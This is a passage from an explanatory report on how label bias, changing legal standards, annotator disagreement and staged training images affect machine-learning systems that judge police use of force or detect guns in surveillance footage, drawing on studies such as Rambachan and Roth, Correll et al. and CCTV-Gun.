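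Page also points out that an officer's account affects how a department classifies the case. If a person makes a sudden movement and pulls out a gun, the officer will probably report seeing a gun, and the department will record an ordinary shooting of an armed suspect. "Suspicious movement" then mostly applies to cases where no gun turned up. A model trained on written reports would learn that "officer saw a gun" is an excellent predictor of a gun, partly because officers wrote those words after finding one. That information isn't available when someone has to decide whether to shoot.

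### How an error spreads to other objects

The phone error can also affect objects that never appear in the records. One simple kind of model handles a new object by averaging the labels of its training cases, with more weight on the more similar ones. Suppose 60% of the cases with phones have the label "shoot", compared with 5% of the cases with empty hands. If a new object gets a weight of s for its similarity to a phone and the remaining 1 − s for its similarity to an empty hand, the model's probability of "shoot" is

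0.60 × s + 0.05 × (1 − s)

This gives 54.5% for a dark leather wallet with s = 0.9, so with a 50% cut-off the model returns "shoot". It gives 43.5% for a hairbrush with s = 0.7, so the model returns "hold". The model wrongly returns "shoot" for any such object with s above about 0.82. A developer who checked the records for mislabeled wallets would find none, because the records contain no wallets.

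A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers and tends to give similar answers to images with similar lists. Training determines which images get similar lists, so the developer can't find the affected objects just by asking what looks like a phone to a person. If every small dark object in the training data had the same label, training did little to make the network distinguish between them.

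Corrections spread in the same way. If the developer relabels all the phone cases as "hold", the wallet's probability falls from 54.5% to 0.5%, without anyone collecting a picture of a wallet.

### When training on outcomes reverses a bias

Outcome labels are the obvious way to correct the phone cases, but they usually exist only for people officers chose to search or shoot, and that choice may be biased. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) analyzes this problem using searches of pedestrians for contraband. It finds that, under certain assumptions, more bias against a group in the searches makes the trained model more favorable to that group.

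In their model, officers see everything that later goes into the records, such as the person's age and the time and place. They also see things that do not, such as how the person behaves. From all this they estimate the probability that the person is carrying contraband. A find is worth 1 to the officer and every search costs c. A biased officer gets an additional payoff τ from searching a Black person. The officer searches when the expected payoff is at least zero, which means

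- for white pedestrians, when the estimated probability is at least c
- for Black pedestrians, when it is at least c − τ

The developer then gets the records, with outcomes for the searched people only.

The table covers 100 Black pedestrians whose recorded details are identical (the numbers are again invented). Officers can see that 20 of them behave very suspiciously and have a 50% chance of carrying contraband, 30 behave a little oddly and have a 20% chance, and 50 behave normally and have a 4% chance. On average, 10 + 6 + 2 = 18 of them carry contraband, so the correct prediction from the recorded details alone is 18%. The cost c is 0.4. The last three columns give the model's prediction for each person under three choices of label.

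| Bias τ | Lowest probability that leads to a search | People searched | People found with contraband | Label: contraband, among searched people only | Label: searched or not | Label: contraband, with unsearched people counted as having none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 15% | 50 | 16 | 32% | 50% | 16% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 100 | 18 | 18% | 100% | 18% |

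Unbiased officers search only the most suspicious people, so a model trained on those searches predicts high risk for everyone with the same recorded details. Biased officers also search people who behave normally, which lowers the average risk among those searched and therefore the prediction. Rambachan and Roth prove this by writing the prediction as the true average risk for people with those details plus the average extra suspicion among those searched. Lowering the threshold for a search can only reduce the second part or leave it unchanged.

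Now add 100 white pedestrians who are the same in every respect, and suppose τ is 0.25. A model trained on what the searches found predicts 50% for the white pedestrians and 32% for the Black pedestrians, so a rule that searched everyone above 40% would search all the white pedestrians and none of the Black ones. A model trained on the officers' decisions predicts 20% for the white pedestrians and 50% for the Black pedestrians, so the same rule would do the opposite. The third label also passes on the bias, though more weakly here (10% for white pedestrians and 16% for Black pedestrians). Rambachan and Roth call the first result *bias reversal* and the other two *bias inheritance*.

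Bias reversal is a claim about the direction of change. A model trained on real searches may not favor Black people overall, because the two groups may differ in other ways. The original searches are also still harmful. With τ at 0.40, officers search 80 more people than unbiased officers would, and 72 of them are carrying nothing.

Rambachan and Roth also tried this on New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which contain over 350,000 searches. They kept only stops of Black and non-Hispanic white people that had led to a search. They used half of these stops to model a person's probability of carrying contraband, with the officer's stated reason for the stop as one input. In the other half, they treated people as unsearched if their estimated probability was below a cut-off that differed by race, and then trained new models without the stated reasons. They always counted half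 of the stops as searched, but varied the share of those searches that were of Black people from 80% to 95%. As the simulated bias increased, fewer Black people were in the top half of predicted risk when the label was contraband among the searched, and more were with either of the other labels. This is good evidence that the result holds with limited data and realistic records. It isn't evidence that New York's officers were biased in this way, because the simulation imposed the bias.

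The reversal depends on several assumptions:

- Officers notice something informative that the records omit. Otherwise, everyone with the same recorded details is equally likely to carry contraband, and it makes no difference which of them officers search.
- Officers rank people within each group sensibly and are biased only in where they set the bar. Independent random errors in their estimates don't overturn the result, under a technical condition on how those errors are distributed. Rambachan and Roth warn that stereotypes, or noisier judgements about one group, might.
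- Officers record what they find honestly. Planting evidence on Black people, or overlooking it on white people, would put bias into the outcome label itself.
- The model knows each person's race or can work it out from other details. If it can do so only partly, the gap between the groups may move either way.
- The developer trains on the searched cases without correcting for how officers selected them.

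Applied to shootings, the model implies that if officers fire at Black people on weaker evidence, a system trained on the label "the officer fired" inherits the bias. Training on whether the people whom officers shot were armed could reverse the bias, since a smaller share of the Black people in those files would have had a gun. But a developer could easily create the third label by mistake, by combining shooting files with ordinary stops and entering "unarmed" for everyone whom officers neither shot nor searched. The system would then inherit the bias again. The theorem doesn't cover the label "justified". Like the contraband label, it exists only for selected cases, but it records another human decision, and reviewers may have biases of their own.

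### What a "justified" label means in law

Under the reasonableness test from *Graham v. Connor* (1989), courts take the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, given what the officer knew at the time. They consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether they were resisting arrest or trying to flee.

If an officer reasonably mistakes a phone for a gun, a court assesses the shooting as if the phone had been a gun. The same case can therefore be correctly labeled both "justified" and "unarmed." A system trained on the "justified" label learns which mistakes the law excuses, but a buyer probably wants a system that avoids those mistakes.

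Page quotes a 2001 federal appeals court decision that an officer need not wait to see a weapon if a fleeing suspect "turns and moves as though to draw a gun". Her own argument is about morality rather than law. She thinks a policy of allowing officers to fire in response to such movements is defensible during a known violent crime, such as a robbery in which the suspect has already shot a bank teller. In other encounters, she finds the case for it extremely weak, whether or not the person is behaving aggressively. If she is right, the same hand movement needs different labels depending on what happened earlier, and a model that receives only the movement lacks the information to determine which label applies.

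The reliability of a label also depends on the type of review. In a civil suit, an officer can claim *qualified immunity*, a defense that protects officials unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. An officer can therefore win even if the force was unreasonable, and a developer who records that win as "justified" mislabels the case. In criminal reviews, the problem is that charges are rare. Experts cited in WHYY's *2 Sacramento cops who shot Stephon Clark won't face charges* blamed court decisions that allow deadly force whenever an officer reasonably fears harm. If prosecutors brought charges in two out of 100 shootings, a system that always returned "justified" would agree with 98% of the labels without having learned anything about force.

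### When the law changes

In April 2016, a traffic officer named Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes near Houston over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the car's doorsill and, two seconds later, fired the first of two shots, killing him. The lower courts ruled for Felix under the "moment-of-threat" rule, which allowed them to consider only those two seconds. In *Barnes v. Felix* (May 2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule and held that courts must consider all the relevant circumstances, including what led up to the shooting.

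This is a concept shift, because a court may now have to give a different answer about the same encounter. The developer's labels are out of date even if, as a lawyer might say, the old answers were always wrong, since the Supreme Court held that the rule conflicted with its earlier decisions. The shift casts doubt on labels from deadly-force cases that courts decided under the narrow rule. *Barnes v. Felix* (Higginbotham, 2025), an appeals court opinion issued after the Supreme Court sent the case back, lists the Second, Fourth, Fifth and Eighth federal appeals circuits as having used that rule. Most of the other circuits already looked at the whole encounter, so labels from their cases are largely unaffected.

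A developer can't correct the doubtful labels by switching them all from "justified" to "unjustified". As the Supreme Court noted, earlier events can make an ambiguous movement look either more threatening or more innocent. In one of its previous cases, officers fired at a car that had almost stopped, but the driver had just led them on a five-minute chase at speeds sometimes above 100 miles per hour. Someone would have to review each case again, and they would lack the necessary information if the developer had kept only the last two seconds of video. Felix arguably created the danger himself by jumping onto the car, and the Court did not decide whether that counts against an officer. Labels for such cases therefore remain uncertain even after a review.

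In Barnes's own case the label stayed the same. In September 2025 the appeals court ruled for Felix again, this time under the broader test, emphasising the danger of a driver fleeing into traffic. Yet Patrick Higginbotham, the judge who wrote that opinion, had written in 2024 that he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he had been allowed to consider everything. Fomby and Fomby (2026), the lawyers asking the Supreme Court to hear the case again for Barnes's mother, stress in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that nothing in the case had changed in between. They are advocates, but Higginbotham's two opinions do contradict each other. The Supreme Court's guidance had changed, since four justices had written separately about the risks that fleeing drivers pose, and Higginbotham relied heavily on their opinion. Experimenters have measured how often different people disagree about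 force, whereas this is a case of one judge contradicting his own earlier view of the same shooting.

Even the outcome label was unstable. Higginbotham called Barnes "unarmed" in 2024, as SCOTUSblog reported, but in 2025 he noted that investigators had found a loaded handgun under the driver's seat. Barnes was "armed" only if a gun within reach counts. Under *Graham*, a gun that Felix did not know about can't justify the shooting.

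Clark's death helped prompt a California bill that, according to WHYY, would allow deadly force only if officers had no reasonable alternative, such as non-lethal force or calming the situation. In effect, force would have to be necessary, not merely reasonable. The law that took effect in 2020 kept part of the older reasonableness standard, because the test is whether the officer *reasonably believed* that deadly force was necessary.

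This casts doubt on older California findings of "justified" where the officer had an alternative, such as taking cover, waiting or using a less lethal weapon. Older findings of "unjustified" should mostly stand, since force that failed the looser test would rarely pass the stricter one. The finding in Clark's case is among those in doubt, because the reviewers applied the older standard. A new review might still reach the same result, because the officers said they believed he had a gun.

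The state law doesn't replace the constitutional test, which still governs federal civil rights suits. The same California shooting can therefore be lawful under one and unlawful under the other, so a developer needs to record which law each label refers to.

Mixing old and new labels can hide the change completely. Suppose 100 California cases look alike in the records. Ninety are from before the new law, and all of them are labeled "justified". Reviewers found seven of the ten newer cases unjustified, so "unjustified" is the more common label among those, but 93 of the 100 cases overall are labeled "justified". Dropping the older cases would fix this but leave only ten to learn from, and new labeled cases arrive slowly. For example, the California Department of Justice published its report on Romero's death in April 2026, more than three years after the shooting.

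## What experiments show about how people judge force

Real cases rarely show why people disagree about force, because each shooting differs from the next in many ways. In an experiment, researchers can keep the encounter the same and change one thing that should make no difference, such as the race of a man holding a phone. If people's answers change, any labels based on those answers will change too, and so will a model trained on those labels.

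### The race of the person

In February 1999, New York police officers fired 41 shots at Amadou Diallo, an unarmed man who had reached into his pocket. His death prompted the psychologists Correll, Park and colleagues to build a video game, described in *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002). They photographed 20 young men, ten Black and ten white, holding either a gun or a harmless object (a can, a camera, a phone or a wallet). On each of 80 turns, a few empty street scenes flashed past and then one of the men appeared. The player had 850 milliseconds to press "shoot" if he had a gun and "don't shoot" if he did not. The researchers had chosen the objects, so they knew the right answer every time, which is rarely possible with police files.

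The 40 players in the first experiment were students, nearly all of them white. On average they shot armed Black men after 544 milliseconds and armed white men after 554. They were slower to press "don't shoot" for unarmed Black men, at 634 milliseconds, than for unarmed white men, at 623. These differences are tiny, and players made errors on only 4% of turns. In a second experiment the researchers allowed less time, and race affected players' errors instead of their speed.

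| Errors under the shorter time limit | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| Armed men whom players failed to shoot | 12.3% | 7.4% |
| Unarmed men whom players shot | 12.0% | 16.5% |

Players could make such errors because they had trouble telling guns from phones, or because they needed too little evidence before shooting. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two. Let H be the share of armed men a player shoots and F the share of unarmed men. Then

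sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). Higher sensitivity means that the player is better at telling the objects apart. A lower criterion means that the player shoots on weaker evidence. The averages in the table give a sensitivity of about 2.3 for white men and 2.4 for Black men, which is almost the same. The criterion is about 0.01 for white men and −0.24 for Black men. So players recognised guns about equally well in both groups but needed less evidence to shoot a Black man, much like the biased officers in Rambachan and Roth's model of searches.

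A model that identified every object correctly and was trained on these players' decisions would give an unarmed Black man a 16.5% probability of "shoot" and an unarmed white man 12%. With a cut-off of 50%, it would return "don't shoot" for both, but if a police force set the cut-off for an alert at 15%, the model would raise a false alarm for every unarmed Black man and for no unarmed white man.

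Choosing different annotators might not solve this. In a third experiment, the size of players' bias was unrelated to their own racial prejudice but varied with how they thought the wider culture stereotyped Black people. In a fourth, Black and white adults from the community showed the same amount of bias. Players also may not have noticed what they were doing, since after the first experiment they could not pick out the faces they had seen any better than by guessing.

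The game's scoring also encouraged players to shoot. They earned 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one, but lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. If p is the probability that the man has a gun, shooting gives the higher expected score when

10p − 20(1 − p) > −40p + 5(1 − p)

which means when p is above one third. Correll and colleagues chose these numbers to imitate an officer's situation, where missing a gun can be fatal to the officer. A robot doesn't face that danger. If failing to shoot cost it only 10 points, it should fire only when p is above 56%. A picture with a 45% chance of a gun would then have the right label "shoot" for a player with the officer's payoffs and "don't shoot" for the robot. This is a numerical version of Asaro's remark that a robot has no right to self-defence.

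Police officers were less biased in their decisions than civilians. For *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll, Park and colleagues gave a 100-turn version of the game to 124 Denver officers, civilians from the communities those officers served, and officers from around the country attending a training seminar. The officers were faster and more accurate overall than the civilians. Race affected both groups' speed in the same direction as in earlier experiments, but only the civilians used a lower criterion for shooting Black men.

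The researchers had predicted this split. The object takes up about 0.2% of the picture, so players have to search for it, and while searching they also notice the man's race. That slows officers too, but the researchers think training helps them avoid pressing the wrong button. An experiment that trained college students supported this explanation. A decision label records only which button someone pressed, not how long they hesitated, so the officers' labels would have been less biased than the civilians'. A developer who pays ordinary annotators to label such pictures quickly may therefore get worse labels than one who uses officers.

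The Denver officers were volunteers who played off duty for $50, and they may have differed from colleagues who declined. Black and white men in the game were equally likely to be armed, so a man's race did not help officers predict whether he had a gun. The University of Colorado Boulder quoted Correll as saying "The short answer is, we don't know" when he was asked whether officers' reactions might reflect what they meet on the street.

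Lois James and her colleagues at Washington State University used a more realistic test and found a bias in the opposite direction. Their simulators play life-size films of encounters to an officer holding a modified pistol. *New police training draws from science of deadly force* (2016), a press release from the university, describes a version offered to police departments. Professional actors play the suspects, a laser sensor tracks each shot, and the 60 scenes are based on James's analysis of real encounters in which both police and suspects used deadly force.

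In a 2016 study, Lois James, Stephen James and Bryan Vila tested 80 patrol officers in a simulator. The officers took about a fifth of a second longer to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and were about a third as likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects as unarmed white ones. Yet most of these officers showed an implicit bias against Black people on a separate test of quick associations.

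Several differences between the designs could explain the conflict:

- Time. In the game, a man appears with the object already in his hand and the player must answer within a second. A film gives the officer time to watch and listen before any weapon appears, and so to correct a first reaction.
- Evidence. The game's players need only identify an object. Officers in the simulator also respond to what suspects say and how they move their hands.
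- Actors. Two actors never draw a gun in exactly the same way. If a Black actor drew more slowly, or kept the gun out of view for longer, officers would seem to hesitate because of his race.
- Observation. Officers who shoot at life-size people in front of researchers may guess what the study is about and take extra care with Black suspects.

The last point is the most disputed. James and her colleagues suggest that officers hesitate because they fear the consequences of shooting a Black person. If so, officers may also hesitate on the street, where a shooting leads to an investigation and perhaps news coverage. But if they were only trying to look good in a laboratory, the result is weak evidence of how they act on the street. The simulator is closer to police work than a two-button game, but officers using it may still be trying to look good. The game controls what people see more tightly,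 but it requires a faster answer than many real encounters do.

So a developer can't correct the labels by a fixed amount. Someone who trusted the game's results might assume that "shoot" labels for Black people rest on weaker evidence, and change some of them to "hold". If the officers had behaved like those in the simulator, these changes would exaggerate an existing difference.

### The training of the officer

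Practice can change officers' decisions to shoot within a single session. Correll and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Plant and Peruche in which officers saw Black and white faces with a gun or a harmless object superimposed on them. In the first 80 trials, officers were more likely to shoot by mistake when the face was Black and to hold fire by mistake when it was white. In the last 80, the bias was no longer statistically significant. A model trained on decisions from the first half of the session could learn a racial bias that a model trained on the second half would not.

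*A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023) reports a much larger randomised trial, which followed 2,070 Chicago officers back to work. The researchers assigned 1,059 officers to a new course of four four-hour sessions, while the rest took other police training. The course taught officers to look for more than one explanation of what they were seeing. For example, they practised describing a scene as a camera would record it, without guessing at anyone's intentions. They also worked through about 12 simulator exercises and discussed with trainers afterwards what they might have missed.

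Over the next four months, officers assigned to the course used non-lethal force about 29 times per 1,000 officers per month, 23% less than the comparison group's rate of about 38. Discretionary arrests, for offences such as disorderly conduct or disobeying an officer, also fell by 23%. They fell by 28% for Black people and a statistically insignificant 6% for everyone else, although the course hardly mentioned race. Trained officers made about as many traffic stops and recovered about as many guns as before, so they were not simply doing less.

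Dube and colleagues randomly chose which officers within each unit and shift received 16 hours of teaching, so the two groups should have met much the same people. Because of the teaching, a model trained on one group's records would predict about 30% more force than a model trained on the other's.

That difference could have arisen in two ways. Trained officers might have judged the same situation differently, which would change the labels. Or they might have talked to people more at the start, so fewer encounters reached the point where force was an option, which would change the inputs. The field records aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, because officers described their tactics only in reports about incidents involving resistance, injury or force.

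A test about four months after the course gives some evidence that the training changed officers' judgements. Trained and untrained officers looked at the same photographs, in which it was unclear whether someone was committing a crime. Trained officers were less likely to conclude that the person was, and they remembered more details that counted against their own conclusion. Dube and colleagues warn that with different photographs the course might have led officers to see more crime. In simulated encounters, trained officers were more likely than the others to shoot people who posed a direct threat, and no more likely to shoot anyone else. This resembles a gain in sensitivity more than a change of criterion, though some of the difference may come from their extra practice with the simulator.

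The evidence on force is weaker than that on arrests. J-PAL's *A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* (2025), a summary from a network of researchers who run randomised trials, marks the fall in force as significant only at the 10% level, meaning that a difference that large would turn up between 5% and 10% of the time even if the course did nothing. Over a full year the reduction was 12%, and the effect seems to have faded. The trial can't show whether the course affected shootings, because its officers were involved in only 20 incidents of lethal force in the year after the course.

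Few developers would learn about such a course from the records they buy. In March 2022, Chicago introduced new use-of-force training for all officers, which included some of the same ideas, so records from before and after that date come from officers with different training. The department had also replaced a four-level scale of force with a three-level one in 2020, and Dube and colleagues could not match the old levels to the new ones.

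### The person watching the video

A developer could avoid relying on officers' split-second decisions by asking other people to watch the footage calmly afterwards, but those viewers still disagree. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the Supreme Court considered a Georgia car chase that ended when a deputy, Timothy Scott, rammed the car of a fleeing teenager, Victor Harris, and left him paralysed. Eight of the nine justices ruled for Scott because they thought the police video showed such dangerous driving that no reasonable jury could side with Harris. The Court put the video online so that anyone could check.

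In a study published in 2009, the law professors Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and Donald Braman showed the video of the chase to about 1,350 Americans. Around three-quarters agreed that the danger justified the use of deadly force. Black viewers, people on low incomes, liberals and residents of the Northeast were more likely than others to side with Harris.

If a quarter of the labels were random typing errors, a majority vote would remove them, as in the clerical example earlier. Here it would give "justified" and hide that some groups disagreed much more often than others. In a closer case, the result could depend on which annotators the developer hired. The study is limited as evidence about juries because viewers answered a survey without deliberating. But annotators don't usually deliberate either, so the survey is fairly realistic for labeling.

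A project at the University of Southern California has measured such disagreement on ordinary police work. *Community-Informed AI Models for Police Accountability* (Graham, Alcocer and colleagues, 2024, revised April 2026) describes the project, which obtained body-camera footage of about 1,000 Los Angeles traffic stops. The researchers hired 44 annotators, including former police officers and people with a history of arrest, and gave them shared definitions of terms such as "respect". They then trained the annotators in small groups with similar backgrounds, so that nobody would feel pressure to adopt someone else's view.

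Two or three people rated each of 295 videos on five-point scales, for example on how respectful the officer was and whether the stop was legitimate policing. The researchers treated each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + effect of the video + effect of the annotator + remainder

The researchers then estimated how much of the variation in answers came from the annotator and how much came from the video. The annotator made little difference for questions of fact, such as whether officers searched anyone. For some of the questions about respect and danger, the annotator mattered about as much as the video or more.

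The average rating for officers' respect was 4 out of 5, so many of the stops were probably similar, which leaves less variation for the videos to explain. The videos might explain a different share of the variation in a set of violent arrests. The calculation also compares individuals, not groups. Former officers may disagree with one another as much as they disagree with people whom police have arrested, and some annotators may simply give more fives.

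If the leanings are individual, averaging helps. Let V, A and R be the variation due to videos, annotators and the remainder. With k annotators for each video, the share of variation in the average rating that comes from the video is

V / (V + (A + R) / k)

If the three are equal, this share is 33% with one annotator, 60% with three and 83% with ten. But if all ten are former officers who lean the same way, averaging their judgments doesn't remove that systematic error.

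Graham and colleagues want to preserve disagreement among annotators instead of averaging it away. They start with a small group and build a model of how its members' ratings resemble or differ from one another. They then recruit new people they expect to disagree in the ways the model has found. Such a model might predict that most former officers would call a stop respectful and most people with arrest records would not. If the department used the model to discipline an officer, someone would still have to decide which prediction to use.

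The 2026 version reports no results from trained models, so it supports the claim that annotators differ but does not yet show that this design can handle their differences. The work also costs roughly $600,000 in annotators' wages, or $600 per stop. The researchers think capturing the city's range of views would probably take hundreds of annotators.

### The wording of the question

Even with the same kind of annotator and the same picture, the label depends on what the developer asks. A developer who distrusts people's opinions about force might ask only about facts, such as whether a person was ignoring commands or had a hand near the waistband, and have code return "threat" if any answer was yes. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this method gives the same labels as asking people directly whether someone broke a rule.

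Researchers invented four sets of rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a policy on dogs in apartments and guidelines for online comments. Each set listed three features that broke the rules. For example, a dog broke the rules if it was large, poorly groomed or aggressive. One group of online workers saw a picture or text and said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rules. Another group saw the rules, said whether the item broke them, and then marked the features that justified their answer. There were 2,000 items for each set of rules, and 20 people in each group judged every item.

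Asking people about facts produced more violations than asking whether a rule was broken, though logically the two methods should agree. On average, the share of people whose answers implied a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. If 60% of the people asked about facts described a dog in a way that broke the rules, only 40% to 45% of those asked about violations might say it broke them, which would reverse a majority vote. The two methods gave significantly different labels for 63% of the meals on which annotators disagreed a lot.

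The code needs only one mistaken yes out of three, but that does not explain the whole gap, because people who judged the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. Missing context did not fully explain it either. A third group answered the same factual questions knowing what the judgement was about, such as clothes for an office or school, and their answers still differed from the direct judgements.

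The researchers then trained image and text models on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct judgements of the rules. Models trained on the factual answers were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. The average loss in accuracy was as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For online comments, changing the labels improved accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points and moving to a much larger model improved it by about 2, but the difference between these gains was not statistically reliable.

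The test favored direct judgements because it treated them as correct. Someone who thinks those judgements are too lenient could conclude that the factual labels were better. None of the rules concerned force, and the annotators were online workers, not officers or jurors. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can't treat factual labels and direct judgements as interchangeable.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether someone broke a rule, because a mistake could harm that person. If this also applies to force, annotators' labels may depend on whose conduct they are asked to judge. Annotators asked whether an officer broke the rules may give the officer the benefit of the doubt, and so accept more shootings than annotators asked whether the person was threatening enough to shoot, who may give it to that person. A developer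 could get both sets of labels from the same video.

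## How gun detectors trained on staged images do on real footage

Gun detectors are a fairly clean test of how missing cases affect a model, because wrong labels matter less here. Annotators disagree about whether an officer was respectful, but they mostly agree on where the gun is in a clear picture. The missing cases are real attacks. Developers train largely on images of guns photographed for a catalogue, carried past a camera for an experiment or rendered with a game engine, and then use the detector to find guns in robberies.

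### What developers use instead of real attacks

Most security cameras never record an armed person, and the footage that does become public is often of poor quality. In *Gun Detection in Surveillance Videos using Deep Neural Networks*, Lim, Al Jobayer and colleagues (2019) examined UCF-Crime, a large collection of surveillance videos from YouTube and LiveLeak, and found only about 26 videos that showed guns clearly. Part of the problem was that the videos had been compressed twice, once when the camera system recorded them and again when someone uploaded them.

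Olmos, Tabik and Herrera (2017), in *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning*, started with 9,100 pictures from sources such as online gun catalogues and advertisements. Their "gun" class was so broad that it included tanks, and the model recognised only 32 of 304 test pictures with pistols. They then narrowed the class to pistols and added pictures of hands holding phones and pens. False positives fell from 191 to 11. Most of those 11 occurred because the model had learned to treat the white background in most of the training pictures as part of the pistol.

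The final collection had 3,000 pictures of pistols in more varied settings, all from websites. A detector trained on it flagged all 304 test pictures with pistols, but also 57 of the 304 without. On seven video clips, most of them from feature films such as *Pulp Fiction*, it found 889 of the 1,923 pistols that a person could make out, or 46%. The video test was harder because the detector also had to mark the pistol's position. It still raised an alarm in 27 of 30 scenes with clearly visible pistols, because an alarm needed successful detections in only five frames in a row.

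Only 48 of those 3,000 pictures showed a gun from a security camera's point of view, according to Lim and colleagues. They therefore filmed people acting out scenes with a replica pistol in front of a real camera, and collected 5,500 images from 250 videos. They labeled the replica "gun". This does no harm if the aim is to notice an attack, but a detector trained on such images cannot learn to tell replicas from real guns, which was the distinction that mattered in Redmond.

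A group at the University of Seville staged a mock attack and added images rendered in the Unity game engine. The group's page, deepknowledge-us' *US Real time gun detection in CCTV An open problem dataset*, lists four types of handgun, five types of rifle, a knife and one smartphone among the rendered objects.

### What average precision measures

A detector draws boxes on an image and gives each one a confidence score. Researchers usually count a box as correct if the area it shares with the annotator's box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. This rule is strict for small objects. If a gun fills a square 16 pixels wide, a box of the right size placed six pixels too far left fails.

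At a given confidence cut-off, *precision* is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the guns that it finds. Lowering the cut-off usually raises recall and lowers precision. *Average precision* combines the two. Each gun in the test is assigned the precision at the highest cut-off at which the detector finds it, or zero if the detector never does, and average precision is the mean of these values.

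Suppose the test images contain four guns and the detector draws five boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The precision is 100% at the first gun, 100% at the second and 75% at the third, and the missed fourth gun counts as zero. The average precision is (100 + 100 + 75 + 0) / 4, or about 69. A score of 10 could mean that the detector found a tenth of the guns with no false boxes, or that it found many more guns but also drew many false boxes.

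Lim and colleagues used this measure to compare two detectors on 45 frames of real footage, chosen because a person could make out the guns. The detector trained only on the Olmos pictures scored 28.1, and the one also trained on staged camera images scored 44.2. On a stricter version of the measure, the second detector scored higher on small guns (18 against 0) but lower on large ones (72 against 80). Staged footage can therefore be much better than web pictures, but the second detector also had nearly three times as many training images, and 45 hand-picked frames are a small test.

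### The CCTV-Gun benchmark

Yellapragada, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a larger comparison in *CCTV-Gun*, marking the handguns and people in images from three sources.

| Source | Content | Images | Images with a handgun | Image size in pixels | Average handgun size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGD | Staged scenes by Lim's group at Monash University | 2,857 | 2,852 | 512 × 512 | 25 |
| USRT | The Seville mock attack, from three cameras | 3,294 | 1,115 | 1920 × 1080 | 47 |
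| UCF | 57 robbery and 17 shooting videos from UCF-Crime | 1,616 | 1,597 | 320 × 240 | 16 |

They tested five detectors, all first trained on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. Three combined the same image-processing network, ResNet50, with different methods of finding objects. The other two used one of those methods, Faster R-CNN, with the newer networks Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T.

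The researchers tested each detector in two ways. In the within-source test, they trained it on part of one source and tested it on another part. In the cross-source test, they trained it on two sources and tested it on all of the third. The table gives the average precision for handguns.

| Detector | MGD, within | MGD, trained on USRT + UCF | USRT, within | USRT, trained on UCF + MGD | UCF, within | UCF, trained on MGD + USRT |
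|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet50 | 86.8 | 47.8 | 43.7 | 22.1 | 43.4 | 3.7 |
| Deformable DETR, ResNet50 | 89.3 | 61.2 | 36.5 | 15.9 | 48.4 | 11.7 |
| DetectoRS, ResNet50 | 87.4 | 60.7 | 48.9 | 25.7 | 54.5 | 10.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 91.7 | 48.5 | 44.8 | 26.2 | 57.4 | 6.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ConvNeXt-T | 88.2 | 47.9 | 48.1 | 27.3 | 56.7 | 7.7 |

On the real robberies and shootings in UCF, detectors trained on such footage scored 43.4 to 57.4, while those trained only on the two staged sets scored 3.7 to 11.7. Scores fell with every change of source, but by far the most on UCF, where detectors kept only 9% to 24% of their within-source score, compared with 53% to 69% on MGD and 44% to 58% on USRT.

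The within-source scores were also a poor guide to which detector to buy. Swin-T ranked first of the five on UCF after training on UCF but fourth after training on staged images, while Deformable DETR rose from fourth to first.

Yellapragada and colleagues then tested whether training on staged images first helps a detector learn from real footage. They took detectors already trained on two of the sources, trained them further on the third, and compared them with detectors trained only on COCO and the third source. On MGD, four of the five improved, by at most 1.2 points. On USRT, three improved and two got worse according to the scores, although the text says that two improved. On UCF, the real footage, none improved after training on the two staged sets. Four got worse, by 3.7 to 11.2 points, and one stayed the same. The researchers suggest that the staged sets may have been too small to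 help.

The detectors did worse on images containing objects that resemble handguns, such as phones, even when the test images came from the same source as the training images. On 29 such images from the MGD test set, the five detectors scored 67.8 to 73.8, 17 to 20 points below their scores on the whole set. Twenty-nine images are too few for a precise estimate, but all five detectors lost about the same amount.

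### Whether staging is the cause

The sources differ in image quality as well as in whether the attack was real. UCF images are small and blurry, and a handgun in them is only 16 pixels across on average. That is 5% of the 320-pixel width, about the same share as in MGD and twice the share in USRT, but a handgun 16 pixels across shows much less detail than one 47 pixels across.

The detectors also had to find people, and those results suggest that image quality explains a large part of the fall. On UCF, they scored 86.5 to 89.5 for people after training on UCF, and 16.0 to 64.4 after training on the staged sets. Actors and real robbers are equally recognizable as people, so acting is unlikely to have caused this difference. In the other two pairings, where the test images were sharper, the scores for people hardly fell, and on USRT they rose slightly.

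Other experiments changed the images but not their source. In *On the influence of artificially distorted images in firearm detection performance*, Corral-Sanz et al. (2024) trained a detector on clean images and tested it on images distorted in ways that included blurring, darkening and shrinking. Random black and white specks reduced its performance by far the most. The Seville group reports in deepknowledge-us' *DISARM dataset* that matching the scale of objects improved average precision on small objects by 13 points.

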